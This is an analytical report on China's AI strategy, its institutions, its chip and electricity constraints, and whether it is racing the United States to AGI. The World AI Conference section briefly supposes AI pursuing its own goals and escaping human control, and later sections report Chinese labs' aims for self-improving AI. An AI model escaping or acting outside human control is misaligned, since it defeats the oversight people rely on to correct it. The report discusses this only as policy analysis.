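# China's stance on the AI race, and how its electricity and chip production affect the balance with the United States

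## What an AI race would mean, who decides in China, and why chips and electricity matter

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the strongest AI models. Chinese companies follow some months behind, mostly with models that anyone may download and run. Companies in both countries need large numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. American firms design the best AI chips, and since 2022 Washington has restricted their sale to China. China's advantage is in electricity, since it generates far more than any other country.

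Politicians and executives often call this rivalry an "AI race". The term covers at least three different contests, and China's leaders may be competing hard in only some of them.

### Three contests under one name

In Washington and Silicon Valley, "the AI race" usually means the competition to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Companies compete with frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Kyle Chan in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The Biden administration reportedly imposed its chip export controls partly to stay ahead of China on AGI, according to The Wire China. The Trump administration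 at first seemed more doubtful about AGI, but it kept the idea that one country's gain is the other's loss.

A different contest is over who puts AI to use fastest, in the economy and in the armed forces. The aim is for factories, hospitals, offices and military units to work better because of AI, and a model somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough for that. The State Council, China's cabinet, made this a national goal in its AI Plus plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through virtually every industry by 2035. Chan's Brookings commentary places most Chinese companies in this contest because they compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products, and talk less than American companies about AGI as a turning point in history. Robotaxis, for example, are in more than 20 Chinese cities, while six American cities permit commercial service, according to Angela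 Huyue Zhang, a law professor contributing to DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). An essay in American Affairs cautions American readers against assuming that China has settled for less than the frontier, since its leaders may sincerely define winning differently.

The remaining contest is for independence from foreign technology, above all from American chips and the software that goes with them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in the DigiChina forum that China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030, includes a push for "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI.

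Effort in one contest can slow a country down in another. When the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a strong Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would presumably have let its companies buy all they could. The limits show that Beijing can put chip independence first when it conflicts with reaching AGI quickly. Beijing may still care about AGI, since a government that expected the contest to last a decade or more might well accept fewer chips now to build a stronger industry later.

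Some analysts think it is misleading to separate frontier research from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) treats them as two pillars of one strategy. Diffusion brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier breakthroughs bring control over core technology, and each supports the other. On this reading, the drive for self-reliance is part of the pursuit of AGI. Johnson may well be right that the leadership wants both, but chips, money and engineers are limited, so officials still have to decide how to divide them between the two.

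### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party outranks China's government. Xi Jinping is the Party's general secretary, the state's president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Below Xi, the main decision-making body is the Politburo, with a smaller Standing Committee at its core. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* maps the organizations under them and concludes that real political power lies with the Party, which works through its own commissions and through Party committees inside state bodies.

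Xi does not chair all of these commissions himself. Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member with an engineering degree, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, according to IGCC's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* argues that recent reforms significantly weakened the State Council in science and technology policy, relative to the Party apparatus that Xi leads.

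The State Council still issues the big development plans, including the AI plans of 2017 and 2025. Ministries and agencies write almost all the detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the work on binding AI rules and requires companies to register and test models before release. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, runs the AI Plus programme and much of the policy on computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds national projects.

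The CAC developed as a regulator of online content, while the NDRC's job is to promote growth. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the balance between control and growth has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how leaders see China's technological and economic position. ChatGPT set off one such shift by exposing an alarming gap with the United States just after a two-year crackdown on technology companies. According to Sheehan, the leadership then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

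None of these ministries commands the military, which answers to the Party. Military AI falls to the Central Military Commission, where a purge had left only two of seven members active by August (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The commission still had only two after the Party expelled 33 people on October 29 (Mann, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026). The two are Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, so top-level decisions about AI in weapons and command rest with them. Zhang previously ran the military's anti-corruption investigations and is now the only officer in the Politburo (Mint, *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*).

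Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build most of China's leading models, and they have a good deal of freedom in doing so. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that the state makes its preferred options cheaper rather than ordering firms to build particular models or use particular chips. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that run Chinese AI processors. Sun's description fits models better than chips, given the limits on H200 imports. Because firms have this freedom over models, a founder's ambition is weak evidence of state policy. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba both speak openly about AGI, which is evidence about their companies and shows, at most, that officials tolerate the goal.

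### How much weight Chinese texts can bear

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese policy comes from published texts, which vary widely in authority. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) gives most weight to documents that the leadership approves collectively after long internal drafting, such as Party Congress reports, five-year plans and Central Committee communiqués. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, considers the Party Congress report arguably the most authoritative of all. But the last such report dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the next congress will not meet until the second half of 2027. The nearest substitute on AI is the five-year plan of March 2026.

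The table ranks the main kinds of text by political authority.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it is best evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, five-year plans, State Council plans | The collective leadership or the cabinet | Settled national priorities |
| Xi's speeches | The top leader | Direction and emphasis |
| Ministry rules and plans | One ministry or several together | What companies and local officials must do |
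| Articles in *Qiushi* | The Party's theoretical journal | The official reading of ideology and policy |
| Articles in *PLA Daily* | The Central Military Commission's newspaper | Themes the military wants officers to absorb |
| Scholars' signed articles | The author | Ideas in circulation |

The order is approximate. Ministry rules rank below Xi's speeches politically, but they can be better evidence of what the state does because companies have to obey them. Joint texts carry extra weight, such as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight bodies signed, including the NDRC and the CAC. A speech's purpose depends on its audience. Xi's address to foreign guests at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, covered in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), served a diplomatic purpose that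 a talk to the Politburo does not.

An article's authority depends as much on its author as on the journal or newspaper that publishes it. CSIS rates *Qiushi* highly partly because top leaders write for it. *PLA Daily* is the commission's official newspaper, according to USC Libraries, but Wang finds that editorials in the Party press carry more authority than commentators' articles, which carry more than ordinary articles. Senior officials may also write only as individuals. In 2015 the head of the Party's history office published an article on the "Chinese Dream" in a Beijing city newspaper under the author's own name. Wang treats the article as an influential opinion, but not as a Party position.

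English translations can also mislead. The Chinese phrase often translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious aim. Party officials repeat set phrases word for word, so a small change in wording can signal a new policy. In 2013 the leadership began describing the role of markets in allocating resources as "decisive" instead of "fundamental", a change that a loose English summary could easily miss. Counting words doesn't solve the problem. Chorzempa notes that the new five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, against six in the previous one, but Wang warns against inferring priorities from counts in a single document. The new plan's separate AI Plus programme is better evidence that AI is a priority.

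Wang also observes that the Party often joins two competing priorities in one phrase and tells officials to pursue both, as in the "integrated approach to development and security". This matters for Johnson's argument because texts that pair frontier breakthroughs with wide deployment are good evidence that leaders want both, but do not show which they prioritize when there are too few chips for both. To learn that, one has to look at what leaders do.

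Secrecy also limits what outsiders can know. Leaders debate policy in internal channels and publish only the result. The main readers of the published texts are the officials who must carry them out, so a goal in a national plan is probably a real one. The absence of a goal is much weaker evidence that leaders don't have it. For example, the leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role in AI, and Sheehan cannot confirm how it works. Access is also getting worse. Victor (2024), writing for American intelligence analysts in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, says Beijing has redoubled its efforts to keep information from potential adversaries.

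### Compute, chips and electricity

Factories, chips and power plants are easier to count than intentions, and they limit what any leadership can do. AI depends on compute, the computing power available for training, which means building a model from data, and inference, which means running the finished model for users. Racing to build AGI takes large amounts of compute for training and experiments, while spreading AI through an economy takes more and more inference as use grows. A country's independence in AI depends on who makes the chips for training and inference.

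A simple relation ties the pieces together:

usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share of time used well

The usual unit for chip performance is the H100-equivalent, the rated processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. A million chips with half that rating count as 500,000 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips, so it overstates the usefulness of chips that are weak in either.

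The share of time that chips are used well depends on software, maintenance and whether the chips are where people need them. The Chinese state can directly help increase it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, reads the five-year plan as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware by pooling computing power nationally and sending work to underused data centers. She cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that cloud utilization is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The gap reflects how many Chinese organizations keep their own servers instead of renting, so it is only an indirect sign of idle AI chips.

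Electricity limits the whole product. Engineers measure the rate of supply in gigawatts and the amount used over time in terawatt-hours. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about what half a million electric kettles draw when boiling at once. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. A data center that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.

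The number of chips that can run is at most the power available divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns 100,000 chips, each with half the computing power of an H100, and that they do useful work 60% of the time. Its usable compute is 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip needs one kilowatt, the site needs 100 megawatts. With only 80 megawatts, 20,000 chips cannot run and the total falls to 24,000. With 200 megawatts, the total is still 30,000, and the company would need more chips to use the spare power.

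## What Chinese leaders and plans say about AGI and competition

Foreign analysts who argue about China's AI goals mostly cite the same five texts: the summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, Xi's speech to ministers in January 2026, the Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026, and Xi's address to the World AI Conference in July 2026. Only the Five-Year Plan contains *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and it uses the phrase in part of one sentence. Chinese leaders talk far more about putting AI to use and ending dependence on foreign technology than about AGI. They have also spoken openly of AI as a field of international competition since at least 2018.

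### Application and self-reliance in 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions an expert lectures and Xi speaks, but the public sees only a summary. In 2025, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Xi wanted China's AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and built on self-reliance. Xi also admitted that China was behind in basic theory and core technologies. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* quotes Xi as saying, "We must face up to the gap."

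Xi used competitive language too. Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, translates one phrase as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, is closer to "get in early and gain an advantage" and contains no word meaning "decisive". The difference matters because many in Washington believe that the first country to reach AGI will win for good. Xi's phrase doesn't express that belief, though it is compatible with it.

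Four months later the State Council set targets in the AI Plus plan. New-generation smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and similar applications should reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the plan's six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

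These are targets for the use of AI, and none of them sets a level of ability that Chinese models must reach or a date for matching American ones. A country could meet them with models some way behind the frontier, though agents would have to be fairly good for people to trust them with real work. Johnson still concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". This is an inference from the plan's ambitious language about agents and a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", since none of the passages Johnson quotes from the plan contains the Chinese term for AGI.

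### Xi's two speeches in January 2026

On January 20, 2026, Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the Industrial Revolution. The text of the speech that *Qiushi* published on April 30, 2026 is much more restrained. It names AI once, as the leading example of a technological revolution that is creating new ways of working, living and studying and also brings hidden dangers. It does not mention AGI or include the phrase "epoch-making". Xi may well have used the phrase when he spoke, but the published text is stronger evidence of policy because it is the version the Party wants officials to study.

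Xi's warning about waste was also broader than the press coverage suggests, and did not single out AI. He told officials to weigh costs against returns when they build infrastructure, and not to ignore shortages or build so far ahead of need that money is wasted. He warned against rushing all at once into "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. Tom's Hardware took this as a warning to provinces about AI spending, which is a reasonable guess given how many Chinese data centers reportedly stand idle.

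Ten days later Xi gave the Politburo a talk on "future industries" that reveals more about priorities. The *Qiushi* text (2026) lists the main directions for 2026 to 2030: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. AGI is not on the list. Xi wanted officials to do the easy things before the hard ones, and to stop local governments from copying one another's projects and "burning money". But he also called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome technological bottlenecks and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of science and industry.

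This is some of the best evidence that Xi has not made AGI a top national priority, because he was telling the country's most powerful body where to concentrate effort. But the list covers industries that planners hope will become new sources of growth. The leadership handles AI separately, with its own plan, so it could have a goal of building AGI that doesn't appear on the list.

### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

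The Five-Year Plan's passage on AGI is the second half of a sentence on AI research. In the first half, the planners encourage innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many systems working together). The second half is 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (*tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing*), which translates word for word as "explore general artificial intelligence development path". Chinese does not mark the plural, so "path" could also be "paths", and the phrase has no word for "toward".

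Specialists have translated these words differently. In the DigiChina forum on the Plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that planners would "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the same forum, translates the phrase as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Costigan argues that "general" in the Chinese term refers to what people can use the tool for, whereas American definitions concern how closely a system resembles human intelligence. By contrast, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

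The case for "general-purpose" starts with the word *tongyong*, which ordinarily means "for general use". Chinese officials use it that way when they talk about models. In June 2025 MIIT officials discussed how to plan "general large models" alongside "industry-specific large models", where the first term can only mean models that serve many purposes. Local governments also use "general artificial intelligence" loosely. Inner Mongolia's 2023 "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" drew more than 120 enterprises, and the organizers paired it with a center for bringing the technology into industry. The phrase there presumably did not mean a machine that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

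The case for "AGI" depends more on the rest of the sentence. By Cowhig's account, more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026, and many of those applications were presumably general-purpose chatbots. It would be odd for planners to "explore" the path to something so many people already have. The wording also resembles a 2023 policy in which the Beijing city government promised to explore new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city helped found in 2020, works on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. A Shanghai notice from April 2025 put embodied and swarm intelligence, both of which are in the Plan's sentence, under the same heading.

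Chinese scholars now use *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the American concept too. A June 2026 Tsinghua University report on AI in China and the United States (Xiao, Sun and colleagues 2026) lists the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* among its themes. The chapter on that theme has the Latin letters "AGI" in its title and compares the two countries' paths to it.

"AGI" is probably the better translation in this sentence, if readers take it loosely to mean AI with broad, human-like abilities. The planners need not have had superintelligence in mind. This reading also fits the word "paths", because Chinese officials and scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice-minister of science, has suggested exploring different paths. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing institute, argues that China will always remain a follower if it only takes the American approach of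 using more computing power and bigger models.

The translation matters less than it seems to, however, because the Plan uses only a weak verb, "explore", for AGI. Elsewhere it calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" and uses military language about storming fortified positions. The government's 2026 work report, a one-year agenda released at the same time, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that the subject is important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

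The plan also gives AGI little space. One online commentator, in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages and suspects that the drafters do not understand what it means. A simpler explanation is that five-year plans are long lists in which many technologies get only a phrase. The AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy, gets its own section. Space is a rough guide to priority, and by that measure AGI ranks well below AI Plus.

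### The World AI Conference and a new organization

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018 (Ma 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he does not mention AGI, but he asks how people should "get along with thinking machines" and wants AI to remain "a trusted tool for humanity" that is always under human control. His domestic goals were familiar ones, such as AI Plus and smart manufacturing.

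Xi called for constant work to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In the January talk on future industries, he had applied the idea to new technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the phrase shows concern about AI pursuing its own goals, which is how Western safety researchers understand loss of control, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Even so, the phrase would be hard to explain if the leadership thought of AI only as a set of ordinary industrial tools.

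Xi presented China as a partner and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But the speech also had a competitive purpose. Xi objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls, and announced the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) reported that Li had proposed such a body at the same conference a year earlier. WAICO is based in Shanghai and began with 29 countries, according to Khaliq (2026).

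China is also offering developing countries practical help. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centers with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum on the conference, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies, which have not done especially well, but wants to see more countries join before calling it a success.

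If Schaefer is right, Beijing is competing over whose models and rules the rest of the world adopts. China could do well in that competition without building the most capable model, because free models that anyone can adapt may be enough for countries that cannot afford American ones. Xi endorsed open source again in the speech, but Schaefer notes that the rising cost of training and the risks of releasing powerful models are making this policy harder to sustain.

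### Chen Yixin on rivalry and Party rule

The bluntest recent statement came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. In Cowhig's translation of an article Chen published on September 13, 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, Chen describes AI as the "main arena" in which countries compete over technology, and as a new field where the major powers contend for strategic advantage. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint (2026) republished paraphrased Chen more sharply, as calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

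Chen did not write that, although the paraphrase is a fair reading of what Chen meant. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* notes that Chen named no country as the rival. But Chen's article singles out American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, as hacking tools that could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*.

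Chen also described AI as a danger to Party rule. The main worry is that "hostile forces" will use it to fabricate political rumors and wage "cognitive warfare" (campaigns to change what people think). According to Cowhig's summary, AI makes this worse because networks of AI accounts can produce persuasive, apparently human discussion cheaply enough for an adversary to do it on an industrial scale. Chen's other worries are attacks on infrastructure, data leaks, espionage, and a "development gap". On the last, Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports Chen's concern that countries ahead in AI could restrict exports, monopolize technical standards and build closed ecosystems.

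Most of these dangers come from other people's AI, so they give China a reason to move faster. The day before the article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI development was moving recklessly fast. Chen's article did not mention slowing down, and the day after it appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American appeals as "fearmongering". Chen wanted China to secure independent control of core technologies, including advanced chips, and to treat innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. Halter (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that Beijing sees the AI race as inseparable from preserving the Party's control.

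Chen's September article has less authority than a plan because it comes from a minister, and as intelligence chief he has professional reasons to stress foreign threats. He has made similar arguments before, including in an April 2026 *Qiushi* article on military AI, which MLex covered in *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). But much of the September article restates Xi's instructions, so its view of AI as a contest among great powers is probably close to the leadership's.

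### Is AGI the goal?

Johnson makes the fullest case that Beijing has long been pursuing AGI but has said so only quietly. In 2017, the State Council's first national AI plan included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects. In 2018, Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones and aim for disruptive breakthroughs. Local governments then adopted the term "general artificial intelligence", with the Beijing institute in 2020 and policies in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025. Johnson argues that the national plans of 2025 absorbed this work, and that the leadership began to see AGI as attainable after DeepSeek released its R1 model early that year.

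Johnson's October 2025 account explains the spending and the institutions well. A government that only wanted better factory software would not found an institute to study human-like cognition or call for breakthroughs in the theory of AI. The account gained further support five months later, when the Five-Year Plan put the phrase into a top-level document.

Johnson's reading fits the wording of the central texts less well. Johnson reads AGI into the AI Plus plan, the April 2025 summary and the MIIT meeting, though none of the passages quoted from them contains the term. The MIIT passage is the weakest support, because "general large models" there means models that aren't specific to an industry. Johnson is also inconsistent, saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name after quoting a 2017 phrase that contains it. Above all, if AGI has been central since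 2025, it is hard to see why the planners would give it only a weak verb and half a sentence, or why Xi would leave it off the January list. Secrecy could explain this, but Chinese leaders have openly stated their ambitions in chips, robots and fusion.

The opposing reading is that China puts application first and that "general AI" means broadly useful AI. The Economist set out this view in May 2025, reporting that *tongyong rengong zhineng* typically refers to a system with multiple uses. It also quoted a vice-premier who said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The AI Plus targets and Xi's insistence on applications fit this reading well.

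But this reading doesn't easily explain the Five-Year Plan's use of "explore", as discussed above, or Beijing's effort in basic research. If the leadership wanted only useful tools, it could leave the most expensive research to the Americans and copy the results, roughly as some Chinese scientists have recommended. Xi has instead asked for original breakthroughs. *Qiushi* also doesn't always use the term "AGI" modestly. One article there described AGI as a tool for "human understanding and transformation of the world", and another contributor has written about an "intelligence explosion". China could also emphasize applications and still want AGI, just as Microsoft can sell office software and still be interested in it.

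Costigan's position lies between the two and fits the texts best. Beijing treats AGI as a worthwhile research subject and lets companies say they want to build it. But the leadership has firmly committed itself to AI adoption and self-reliance, and has not staked the country's future on AGI's arrival.

This could change if officials come to expect AGI sooner. The Economist reported that at least a dozen prominent Chinese researchers and officials had doubted the reasoning ability of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and that Chinese experts generally expected AGI later than Americans did. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can sensibly spend the next ten years on factories and chips, but might choose differently on learning that it could be two or three years away. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, argued in *Qiushi* in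 May 2025 that China should be a fast follower of American innovation and concentrate on cheap, quick applications. By July 2026, he was telling Z.AI's employees that they would spend the next two years working on AI that can improve itself.

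## What the Chinese state and AI companies do, and whether it amounts to a race

China's conduct so far looks more like a fast industrial build-up than a sprint to AGI. Companies are doubling their spending, several founders want to build AGI, and the government increasingly treats AI models and researchers as national assets. But most state money goes to chips and applications, there is no sign of a central AGI project, and the leading start-ups still publish their models. Chinese companies have also been short of chips and money, which may explain some of their restraint.

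### Company spending

Chinese companies are investing between an eighth and a quarter as much in AI as American ones this year, depending on which companies and expenses are counted. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will invest about $100 billion, up from about $35 billion in 2024, as reported by the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026). In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the consultancy Rhodium Group expects AI infrastructure spending by 13 companies, including telecoms operators and AI labs, to double to $139 billion. A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, added the cost of training and running models and estimated $220 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

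| Spending in 2026 | China | United States | China's share of the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large technology companies in each country (SemiAnalysis, Brookings) | about $100 billion | $650 billion | 15% |
| AI infrastructure of 13 companies, against all US data center investment (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 17% |
| All AI-related spending (China Finance 40 Forum) | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |

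The think tank published its figure a month after *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called for more public confidence in Chinese AI, so the think tank may have wanted the gap to look small. Even by its count, China spends about a quarter as much as the United States.

Total investment reflects a country's means more than its companies' effort. As a share of revenue, the largest Chinese companies now invest about as much as the American ones. Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. That was roughly 40% of its revenue, about the same share as Google's. Tencent and Alibaba both spent more cash than they took in. As recently as the second quarter, the investment bank Jefferies found that Chinese cloud companies were investing 25% of their sales and American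 ones 33%.

Tencent's investment drifted down during 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Spending jumped in 2026, when Chinese factories supplied more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be easing. This suggests that the companies had wanted to spend more all along, and that their earlier budgets understated their ambitions. The increase doesn't show what the computing power is for, because serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users also takes a lot of it, and none of these estimates separates that from training frontier models.

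Money may soon matter as much as chips. Revenue from the Chinese companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending, by Rhodium Group's count, and all of China's AI models together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. American companies have filled similar gaps by borrowing, and five of them raised $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and on selling shares, which works only while investors are enthusiastic. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

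### State money

The central government's AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, according to American Affairs. Bank of China, a state bank, has announced plans for a further 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance everything from chips to applications. Cities also compete with each other. Many issue vouchers that pay 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power, usually worth $140,000 to $200,000 and up to $1.1 million in Hangzhou. The vouchers can help a start-up but are far too small to pay for training a frontier model.

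Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Rhodium Group expects that even if state investment became more aggressive, it would favor chips over frontier labs. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if officials cared most about adoption and self-reliance.

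DeepSeek is a partial exception. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first round of outside funding. Most investors got no voting rights and had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls. Only the state AI fund invested directly and kept its votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion.

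These stakes give Beijing a voice in DeepSeek and a reason to rescue it, but they don't make it a government project. In the Manhattan Project, the American government set the goal, paid for nearly everything and gathered the scientists. As far as outsiders can tell, Beijing has done none of this for AGI. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業* relayed Bloomberg's comparison with steel mills and shipyards, industries that the state nurtured and protected until they could export. Steel and ships were important to Beijing, but nobody expected the first country to build enough of them to gain a permanent advantage.

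### Travel limits

The government has been much more forceful about keeping AI experts at home. In 2025, officials advised leading founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials choose people by how much their work matters to the country as well as by rank and employer. In September, they began requiring approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to travel, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). New rules that month also allowed exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect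 'national security'*, 2026).

China has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies in this way. Extending the practice to private AI companies shows the leadership considers their people strategically important. But the immediate worry seems to be losing technology to foreigners. Officials became more anxious after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

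Such rules make Chinese companies less attractive to engineers with international ambitions and may push some to leave early, so a government that cared only about speed might hesitate to impose them. The rules are at least as consistent with protecting an industry as with racing to build AGI.

### The companies that want AGI

At least four large Chinese developers say they are trying to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba among the established companies pursuing superintelligence. An executive at Alibaba's cloud business said in November that it aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, ten times its present capacity, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億* (2026). American Affairs reports that the chief executives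 of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, want to reach AGI by training ever larger language models.

Liang has given the most detailed account of how this might happen, in a four-hour meeting with investors whose transcript leaked in July 2026. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the transcript, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that names and numbers may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it. In the transcript, Liang describes AGI as a staircase. DeepSeek has already taught models to reason step by step and is now working on agents. The next step is continual learning, which Liang considers the biggest gap in today's AI. Unlike a person, who builds up experience while working, a model needs someone to supply the full background for each task.

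After that, Liang expects AI to improve itself. A model that learns continually could "develop the next version" of itself, in words quoted by ifeng (2026), another Chinese site. Liang seems to expect this to happen gradually, as models take over more human work and speed up AI research. He expects robots to come last. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has gone further in one respect, since his company has already declared self-improving AI its work for the next two years.

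Other Chinese labs usually mean something less dramatic by AGI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that people at the labs defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and considered it one of several long-term goals. AI that could do most human work would still transform an economy, but few people at the labs describe AGI as a finish line.

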